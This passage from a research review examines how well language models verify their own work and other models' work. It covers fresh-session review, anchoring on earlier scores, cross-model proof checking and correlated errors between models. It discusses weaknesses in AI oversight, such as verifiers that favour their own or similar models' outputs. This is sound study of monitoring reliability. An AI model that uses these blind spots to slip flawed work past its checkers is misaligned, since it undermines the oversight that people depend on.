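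The layout had no such effect when one model rated another model's patches. AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the patch in an assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models must recognise their own output in some way. A developer who tests a verifier on examples written by other models could therefore miss the bias completely.

Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings of the patch's security risk. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's message and said that the model itself had written it, said that another model had, or did not name an author. A given model's average ratings in these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point. Extending this result to ratings of correctness is an inference.

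The contrast makes sense because a patch in a user's message, even one labeled "You wrote this", is still something a user has sent in for an opinion, while a patch in an assistant turn is part of the model's own side of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a patch in an assistant turn acts as a commitment, because developers train models to behave coherently from one turn to the next. Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that training gives models a lot of practice in responding to outside material and very little in rejecting a claim in their own reasoning. Neither group has traced the mechanism inside a model.

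If this is right, someone who copies a proof into a new session does not need to hide who wrote it. It is more important not to ask "is that correct?" in the session where the model wrote the proof.

### A fresh session for review

Song tested that advice on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained one planted error of each of five types, 150 errors in total. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions. A program matched the problems the model reported against the planted errors.

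| Condition | What the reviewer had | Reported problems that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review | Full session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | Original request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | Full session and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

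F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it. Song calculated it for each review and then averaged the results. Reviews in a fresh session scored higher than second reviews in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Their lead over a single self-review was 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

The first version of the paper claimed that a fresh session was better than both. After rechecking the records, Song withdrew the half of that claim that concerned the single self-review. The original test used only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the single self-review 25.7%. In the second run the self-review was ahead, 28.6% to 25.0%. In the third run the self-review scored 19.4%, but 92% of the descriptions in its reviews also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files.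 Song could not confirm that these were unedited reviews and left the run out. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would have remained statistically significant (p = 0.043), so the conclusion depends on whether the third run's records can be trusted.

The surviving result also has problems. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper that uses the same data, the instructions specified for the second self-review were to focus on parts that the first had not pointed out. If the model followed this instruction and left out errors it had already reported, its second list would score badly even if the two reviews together were better than one. The fresh sessions also produced reviews in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean, and the matching program compared keywords with Korean text. This may have put the fresh sessions at a disadvantage,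 although reviewing in English may also have helped the model.

Of the four conditions, the fresh session that also received the original request is the closest to checking a mathematical proof. It scored 23.8%, lower than the single self-review. Song did not test that difference, and a request for a tutorial is much vaguer than a theorem. Still, the data provide no evidence that reviewing in a fresh session with the original request is better than reviewing in the original session.

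Song also compared which errors the reviews found. Two fresh sessions shared 52% of their findings, and a fresh session and a self-review shared 60%, while overlap with models from other companies was lower. So there was no clear sign that a fresh context led the model to find different errors. Some of this overlap may occur only because certain errors are easier to find, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies.

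### Showing an earlier answer or score

A new session helps only if people keep material from the old one out of it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. They changed their answers 33.2% of the time when their first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible. This is evidence of anchoring, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because the new answer can be worse than the first.

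Scores can also act as anchors, which matters for systems that send a revised proof back to a critic. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, it also saw a note that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text's quality.

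Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the note was present. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 14 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drops were 0.71 points and 22 percentage points. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B was close to zero. When GPT-4.1 graded one text under several versions of the note, the note's presence mattered far more than whether the score in it was 1 or 3.9. The note also contained an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect.

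Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on one GPT-4.1 grading task, where the note lowered the grade by 0.43 points. Neither reduced the drop. It grew to 0.63 points when they asked the model to analyse each criterion step by step, and was 0.46 when they warned it to disregard earlier scores and revision notes.

The warning worked better when the task was to assign labels instead of grades. GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. Among 219 messages, showing the model a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy was 68.0% without the wrong label and 62.6% with it. In a separate group of 222 messages that an older classifier had misclassified, GPT-4.1 labeled 21.6% correctly when it saw only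 the message and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label.

An accept-or-reject verdict on a proof is more like a label than a grade, but a test of one model on one company's messages is weak grounds for relying on a warning. Leaving out the earlier verdict is safer and takes no extra work. The grading effect was much weaker for code review, at 0.05 points, than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, at about 0.3. Code review is probably the closest of these tasks to checking a proof, though the study had only five texts of each kind.

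All the random scores were below the pass mark, so the grading experiment shows only that an earlier failing score can make a judge too strict. In proof checking, such a judge would reject more correct proofs after a revision. Testing for the opposite danger, that a critic accepts a bad proof because an earlier critic approved it, would require attaching high scores to bad work.

### From short tasks to long proofs

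These experiments use sums, puzzles and short worked solutions with a final answer to compare. A research proof may run to dozens of pages, and a single wrong inference can invalidate it. Moving a wrong claim from an assistant turn to a user turn helps the model catch the error when the claim is written out, as in 5 × 16 = 96. A missing step can't be moved because it was never written, and a misquoted theorem may look just as sound in either turn.

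Planted errors also differ from the errors that remain in a finished proof. A reasoning model corrects many of its slips while writing, so those that remain are more likely to be ones it does not recognise as errors. The low recovery rates on models' own mistakes are consistent with this, as is An and colleagues' report that separate calls to one model still missed flaws in proofs. But none of these studies had a model judge each of its own long, expert-graded proofs both in the original session and in a fresh one.

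Such a test would have to include correct proofs. The experiments by Tsui, by Chen and colleagues and by Song used only work that contained errors, so they did not measure how often a change of context leads a model to reject correct work. This is a real risk with a long proof, because the original session may contain an explanation of a definition or shortcut that the finished text leaves obscure. Suppose a fresh context reduced the false acceptance rate from 50% to 40%, but also reduced the true acceptance rate from 90% to 72%. The ratio of the two would still be 1.8, so precision would not change, and the user would wait longer for an accepted proof.

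A fresh context might help more when reviewing long proofs than short tasks. Hours of work on a theorem can leave dozens of drafts and abandoned approaches in the session, any of which could anchor a later judgement. Khullar and colleagues did not study sessions with many turns, and their models wrote each patch in a single step.

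## Experiments in which a different model does the checking

A different model, unlike a fresh context of the same model, has different training from the model that wrote the proof. It usually differs in mathematical ability too, and a stronger model finds more errors no matter who wrote the proof. To show that separate training helps, an experiment has to rule out the new verifier's greater ability as the explanation.

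### Thirty-seven models checking one another

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification, same-family verification and cross-family verification across 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their nine benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions on science, social science and common sense, and three kinds of generated puzzle. The puzzles are Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, products of 4 × 4 matrices, and short logic formulas to be satisfied by making each variable true or false.

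Each verifier received the problem and an answer in a new prompt, which described the answer as a student's and asked the model to assess it as a teacher would. A model checking its own answer got the same prompt as a model checking another model's, so the layout of the conversation cannot explain the differences between the three settings.

Verifier gain, the amount by which checking raises the share of correct answers, was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts, explains much of this difference. Among the 21 models with training beyond text prediction, those that solved more problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Self-verification produced almost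 no gain for the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

The study counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families even though Alibaba developed both, and its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own, larger model. The averages therefore don't measure how much it helps to use another company's model as the checker.

A more serious problem is that the three averages cover different errors. When a strong model checks itself, all the wrong answers come from a strong generator, mostly on hard problems. When it checks other families, the wrong answers also include blunders by models a hundredth of its size. A strong verifier could accept more of its own wrong answers for that reason alone.

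### How similar two models are

Lu and colleagues also asked whether verifiers are more lenient towards solutions that resemble their own. They used an embedding model to convert each solution into a list of numbers, or vector, so that solutions with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. For each problem, they took the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors, which is 1 if the directions coincide. The average over problems is the similarity of the two models. The twelve models gave 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs, counting each pair twice, once with each model as the generator.

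The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models were more similar, within and across model families. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure of similarity, based on how predictable the generator's text was to the verifier, gave similar results.

Similar solutions are only indirect evidence that two models share a blind spot. Two models that solve nearly every problem will produce similar solutions because both are right, and if the generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points. Comparing only the wrong answers would be a more direct test.

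### What reasoning training changed

Lu and colleagues compared base Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with versions that had received further training, including training to reason. The further training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also led the models to reject fewer of their own correct answers but accept more of their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-verification fell. The models became better at checking answers from other model families, and Qwen3 improved more than Qwen2.5.

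Verifier gain can never exceed the generator's failure rate, which explains part of that fall. Training that makes a model right more often lowers this limit when the model checks itself, but not when it checks other models. The limit doesn't apply to the false acceptance rate, so it can't explain why that rate rose.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors for a second check to catch. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

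An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 40 of a model's first 100 drafts are wrong, and the model can recognise 30 of those 40 errors. If it never checks while solving, a separate review accepts the other 10 wrong answers, for a false acceptance rate of 25%. If it checks while solving and repairs the 30, only 10 wrong answers remain, and the review accepts all of them, for a false acceptance rate of 100%. If the review never rejects a correct answer, verifier gain falls from 26 percentage points to zero. The model's ability to find errors is the same in both cases, and it has no bias toward its own work.

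The keyword search is a weak test of this idea. It shows that a model wrote "wait", but not that the model then found anything, and it also counts uses of the word that have nothing to do with checking. The four families also differ in many ways besides this habit. Tsui's finding that reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors in their own turn supports the explanation, because it suggests that checks made during solving are effective. A better test would run one model, such as Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on and off, and compare how many of the wrong answers from each setting the same verifier accepts.

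Even if the explanation is right, the surviving errors could be hard for everyone to catch, or only for models with the same training. A different verifier helps much more in the second case.

### The same wrong answers shown to six models

An experimenter can separate these possibilities by giving several verifiers the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models that read images as well as text. The models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context that didn't identify which model had written them. The analysis accounted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how easy each model's errors were for any verifier to accept.

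All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

Anchoring on the proposed answer is unlikely to be the main cause. When the models answered the question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. The author was hidden and the conversation was removed, which leaves what the model learned in training, and perhaps some recognition of its own style, as the cause.

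This is better evidence than Lu and colleagues' averages that a model has particular trouble detecting its own errors. But it may exaggerate the problem for mathematics, because a proof sets out steps that can be checked, whereas a model that cannot see a fracture in an X-ray has nothing further to inspect.

Lu and colleagues' results have the opposite problem, since they concern mathematics but rarely proofs. In their mathematical tasks, an answer counts as correct if the final result matches the answer key. A verifier that rejects a right answer because the reasoning is faulty is therefore marked wrong. A verifier can also succeed by solving the problem itself and comparing results, which would not work for a proof of a given statement.

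### Choosing between two research-level proofs

*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tested cross-model checking on proofs. The benchmark contains 300 statements from papers presented between 2020 and 2026 at three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. For each statement, the generator receives the necessary definitions and earlier results, up to about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and must write the proof. Hiding lemmas that the published proof relies on can make a task harder.

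The generator in the main experiment was Colosseum, a Google system, which *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Colosseum explores several strategies, splits the most promising one into sections, proves each section separately, and sends the assembled proof to a verifier. It then responds to the verifier's objections by revising the proof or trying a new strategy. It solved 162 tasks in a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 165 in a run with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

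The two runs solved 217 different tasks between them, 110 of which both runs solved. Only the other 107, which one run solved and the other did not, test the ability to choose between the two proofs.

For each task, the model behind one run wrote eight independent critiques of the other run's proof. If the model judged the proof correct in at least five of them, the system submitted it. Otherwise, the system submitted the proof from the critic's own run, which got no critiques at this stage. The system had no access to the benchmark's grader or the published proofs during selection.

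| Rule for choosing | Tasks solved, out of 300 | Correct choices among the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the Gemini 3.1 Pro run | 162 | 52 |
| Always the Gemini 3.7 Flash run | 165 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier | about 194 | about 84 |
| Eight critiques by the other model | 213 | 103 |
| Perfect choice | 217 | 107 |

The exact cutoff hardly mattered. The number of correct proofs stayed between 205 and 213 whether a proof needed only one favourable critique to be kept or all eight. The critiques must therefore have been nearly unanimous, and correct, on most of the tasks that affected the total.

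Gemini 3.1 Pro was also nearly unanimous about its own proofs, with all its repeated judgements agreeing in 93.4% of the cases where it accepted one. Even the strictest voting rule, which rejects a proof after one unfavourable judgement, would reverse only 6.6% of its acceptances, so asking again yields little new information. Unanimity alone doesn't show that a verifier is biased, since a perfect one would be unanimous too.

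Lin and colleagues' result in the third row of the table helps show where the improvement came from. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier chose between the two proofs, the system solved about 29 more tasks than the better single run. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having two proofs and a way to choose between them. Replacing the self-check with the other model's critiques added about 19 tasks.

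The change of model may not be the only reason for the result on those 19 tasks. Colosseum revises its proofs in response to its own verifier's objections, so it has had many chances to produce a proof which that verifier accepts. It did not use the other model's critiques to write the proof. As with a generator trained against one verifier, a check by a model outside the process is more informative, even if that model is no better. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro write eight new critiques of its own finished proofs, with the same instructions as the other model, would show how much of the advantage comes from using a different model.

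### Two models from one developer

The two generators and the grader in the experiment are all Google models. Lu and colleagues found only small gains when the checker and generator come from the same model family, so the success of the two Gemini models needs explaining.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Lu and colleagues treat Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and by that convention Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 3.7 might be separate too. Two generations of a developer's models can differ considerably in their training. In Lu and colleagues' study, same-family verification mostly meant checking by a larger or smaller model of the same generation.

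The two studies also count different mistakes. On the 83 tasks that neither run solved, approving a wrong proof did not count against the critic, because the alternative was also wrong. Shared errors are most likely on these tasks, since both models failed them. Lu and colleagues' false acceptance rate counts every wrong proof the verifier accepted, whether or not the verifier could have solved the problem. The 103 correct choices out of 107 are therefore weak evidence of how far a user could trust a single accepted proof. Paparas and colleagues also report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 for how well the critiques ranked correct proofs above wrong ones, which is good but less impressive.

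Grading errors could also have inflated the result. The grader consists of four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash, each comparing the submitted proof with the published one, and at least three must accept. If the critic and the grader miss the same flaw, a wrong proof counts as a correct choice, though access to the published proof should reduce this risk. The grader agreed with human experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct, but Lin and colleagues note that these proofs were used to tune its instructions. An error rate of 10% would affect 30 of the 300 tasks, more than the 19 that separate cross-model critique from the self-check. Errors unrelated to the selection method should largely cancel out in that comparison, but errors the grader shares with the critic would not.

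Differences in the models and the task may also matter. The Gemini models are much stronger than the open models that Lu and colleagues tested, and they wrote eight critiques instead of one. A full proof gives a critic more to examine than a short answer does.

Grades from human experts suggest that models need not be lenient towards proofs from their own family. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had five models prove 272 statements at the level of advanced university courses. Human experts graded the proofs, as did seven judge models. The judges showed negligible favouritism towards their own families once the analysis allowed for the experts' grades and each judge's general strictness. The largest effect, for Gemini, was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the judges had an expert-refined marking scheme for each problem. A scheme that lists what a proof must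 establish can help a judge notice gaps it would otherwise miss, so the result may not hold for a verifier that has only the problem and the proof.

These results make it plausible that two generations of one developer's models can catch many of each other's errors, at least on problems that one of them can solve. None of the results shows how much more a verifier from another company would have caught on the same proofs.

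### A different judge or more votes

The selection rule in TCS-Bench combined a different judge with eight votes. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding votes from a single judge. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b judge each proof up to 64 times, and rejected a proof when the share of unfavourable votes passed a threshold set to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. The share of wrong proofs rejected rose with the number of votes and then levelled off. On a set of competition problems, voting rejected 38% of the wrong proofs.

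The same model did much better with a different procedure. It searched the whole proof for possible errors, then searched smaller and smaller parts, and then judged each suspected error separately. With the same limit on how many correct proofs could be rejected, this procedure rejected 70% of the wrong ones. On research-level problems, it rejected 58% of wrong proofs, compared with 36% for voting. A model can therefore do poorly at checking its own proofs because of how it searches for errors, as well as because of which errors it can recognise.

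*LLMs as a Jury* (Ning Liu, 2026) compares votes from one model with votes from several on seven benchmarks. Qwen3-235B writes 12 candidate solutions to a problem, and three models from other developers act as jurors. Unusually, the jurors never see the candidates. Each juror solves the same problem once, and the system selects the candidate whose final answer matches the most jurors' answers.

The jury selected a correct answer on 56.7% of the 30 problems in AIME-2024, an American school competition. This was the highest possible score, because none of the 12 candidates was correct on the remaining problems. A majority vote among the candidates was right on 36.7%, and letting Qwen3-235B score its own candidates gave 30.0%. On 674 olympiad problems, the jury reached 72.6%, the majority vote 65.4% and self-scoring 62.2%. The highest possible score was 79.1%, the share of these problems with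 at least one correct candidate.

These comparisons don't separate the effects of the number of votes, the differences between models and the models' ability. Adding votes alone did little. On AIME-2024, 32 answers from Qwen3-235B scored 43.3%, while one answer from each of four models scored 70.0%. But some of the four models were stronger than others, and removing either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the panel's score to 77%.

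Ning Liu also compared mixed panels with single-model panels, holding ability and the number of votes fixed. The single-model results were averaged over four models, each giving two, three or four answers, while in the mixed panels each answer came from a different model. On AIME-2024, the mixed panels were ahead by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five problems. On AIME-2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points. Using different models thus helped a lot on one small test and hardly at all on two others, even though errors by models from different families were, on average, less correlated than errors in repeated answers from one model.

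A jury of this kind can compare numerical answers, but it cannot check a proof directly, because the theorem already states the conclusion that every proof must reach. If three other models also prove the theorem, that is some evidence that the theorem is true, but the original proof may still be wrong.

In the experiment with planted errors, Song compared two pairs of reviews to separate the effect of a second model from the effect of a second review. A review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors. Two reviews by Claude, in separate fresh sessions, found 42.7%. The 14-point difference is statistically significant, although it comes from the first of three runs, in which Claude's reviews found unusually many errors.

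On the 29 pieces of work with complete records, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Using a different but weaker model brought no clear benefit. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the finished work, had an F1 score of 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for reviews by Claude in a fresh session.

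Outside reviewers also raised 1,995 false alarms. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and 136 of those 187 were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. Nobody checked this classification by hand. A proof verifier could likewise reject a correct proof for citing a recent theorem that is in the generator's training data but not in its own.

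## How often different models make the same mistakes

If two models tend to get the same questions wrong in the same way, neither is much of a check on the other. Researchers can measure this tendency by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers, without asking any model to verify anything.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used only these questions because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

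| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| The same, if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if both models come from one company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

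The last three rows come from a regression, so each gives the change associated with one feature when the other measured features are held constant. On HELM, the regression predicts 62% agreement for two models of average accuracy from the same company and 74% for two unusually accurate models from different companies. This is discouraging because people would want accurate models as verifiers.

Some models made very similar mistakes even though they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

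They also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right when both models gave it. A verifier that checks an answer by solving the problem itself would also accept a wrong answer if it made the same mistake.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

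Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity over all questions, including those that the models get right. They therefore have to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. For a set $D$ of questions, where model $j$ gives option $o$ the probability $p_j(o)$,

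$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the figure for two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If $\bar p_j$ is the average probability that model $j$ gives the correct option, and question $x$ has $n_x$ options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1}.$$

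A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models would. If two models agree on 90% of a set of four-option questions and each is right half the time, expected agreement is 33% and $\kappa_p$ is 0.85. If each is instead right 90% of the time, expected agreement is 81% and $\kappa_p$ is 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges marked the free answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate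 on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the share of its answers the judge accepted averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which left correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. But Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and a model may be better or worse at answering without options, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in the quality of the free answers.

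Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's errors with those of other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

Two models can pick the same "wrong" option without sharing a blind spot, because the option may be so tempting that most test-takers would choose it, or the answer key may be wrong. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) similarly warns that many students may choose the same wrong option because the answer was miskeyed or a second option is also defensible, rather than because they share a misconception.

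Faulty answer keys could even produce the trend of more accurate models agreeing more often when they are wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of four-option questions, and that good and mediocre models alike give the truly correct answer to these. Suppose also that two mediocre models are marked wrong together on 25% of questions, and two good models on 6%. If each model picks a wrong option at random on the other joint errors, the mediocre models will agree on 39% of their joint errors and the good ones on 56%, even though neither pair shares real mistakes more often than chance.

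Kim and colleagues' measure treats all wrong answers alike, but they note that some may be closer to correct and so attract more accurate models. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained the trend they found, and models were only slightly more similar on those questions. That makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys.

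Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the objection more thoroughly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors*.) They reanalysed the same leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each combination of question and answer option its own difficulty. After they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

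However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so questions that expose a blind spot shared by every model will simply look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone. The correlation among these models reappeared as other companies' models were added. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, and concluded that the leaderboard data are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

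Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting or because their training left them with the same blind spot. In both cases, the second model fails to catch the first one's error. The cause matters when choosing a replacement verifier, because a differently trained model might not share the blind spot but would probably still choose an answer that tempts every model. If the answer key is wrong, models can be marked as sharing a mistake when their answer was correct.

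### Problems without options

Open-ended mathematics problems don't offer the tempting wrong options that multiple-choice questions can. In the jury experiment described earlier, Ning Liu also recorded how often four models from different developers all gave the same wrong final answer. This happened on none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and 4.0% of the olympiad problems. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it happened 14.3% of the time. Ning Liu attributes the high figure to models coinciding because the number of options is limited, but four models picking at random among nine wrong options would all choose the same one only once in 729 times, so either something else must have drawn them to the same option or the answer key was wrong.

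Models can also fail on the same problem with different wrong answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. Each question was answered correctly by at least one model when options were given, but every model failed on ten of the questions without them. Guessing among four options probably explains some of the difference, because when many models guess, at least one is likely to be right.

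Grading faults may have inflated these counts, because a grader that rejects correct answers for their format will often reject the same answer from every model. The best of Chen's 67 models scored 84% on the MATH-500 problems, while the four older models in Ning Liu's panel reached 96% by consensus on the full set. The panel scored only 37% on the science benchmark from which Chen took the 79 questions, but Chen's models averaged 66% on the multiple-choice questions among them.

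### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements require correct answers for comparison, which nobody has for a new proof. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much shared error can be established without correct answers. They had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims from five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They call the share of false claims that both models accept "false agreement". It depends on each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors, as with any two correlated checkers.

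Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, and it is a guaranteed minimum for how often the two models agree on a false claim. Errors in the answer key don't affect it, as long as exactly one claim in each pair is true.

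Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. The method can't detect the other four errors, because if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and don't show which claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher floor is possible without further assumptions.

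On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, while the guaranteed floor was only 2% to 11%. The floor falls as models become more consistent, and it is zero for two models that never contradict themselves, however many errors they share.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried reading the models' internal states, since two models might give the same answer for different internal reasons. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether a claim was true. When both methods accepted the same share of claims, false agreement fell from 13.3% with the models' written answers to 9.1% with one type of probe. It fell because the probes were more accurate. The part that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

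The probes' shared errors were also harder to detect through contradictions. On the same three datasets, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in 23% to 73% of cases of false agreement, compared with at most 5% for written answers. Some of this gap arose because the probes were trained on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers, and because the models tended to answer "yes", which produces contradictions. The gap narrowed when Gorbett and colleagues removed these two influences.

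They then trained another classifier to detect false agreements from the internal states of both models. Its AUROC was 0.82 on data like its training data, but only 0.64 on new datasets. Using both models' states worked no better than using one model's, so each model's state seems to contain signs of that model's own errors but little extra information about shared ones.

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered the rate of false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs of models, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than checking who made the models. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that some claims, such as popular misconceptions, are hard for every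 model.

### From wrong answers to wrong steps

These percentages don't estimate how often models make the same mistakes in proofs. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, but a long proof can fail at any step, so two models that both fail to prove a theorem may well make different mistakes. The wrong answers in open-ended mathematics are scattered, which also suggests this.

A verifier, however, can only accept or reject a proof. It accepts a wrong proof if it misses the generator's mistake, even if it wouldn't have made that mistake itself, and two verifiers that miss the mistake for different reasons both accept the proof. In this respect, checking a proof is closer to judging whether claims are true or false than to answering a question. But the claims in Gorbett and colleagues' study were short, and the models answered without reasoning first. No model judged its own or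 another model's writing, where errors may be more correlated.

Studies of models as judges find that their errors overlap strongly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was about as informative as two independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the models found a contradiction in an item that humans had not labeled as one.

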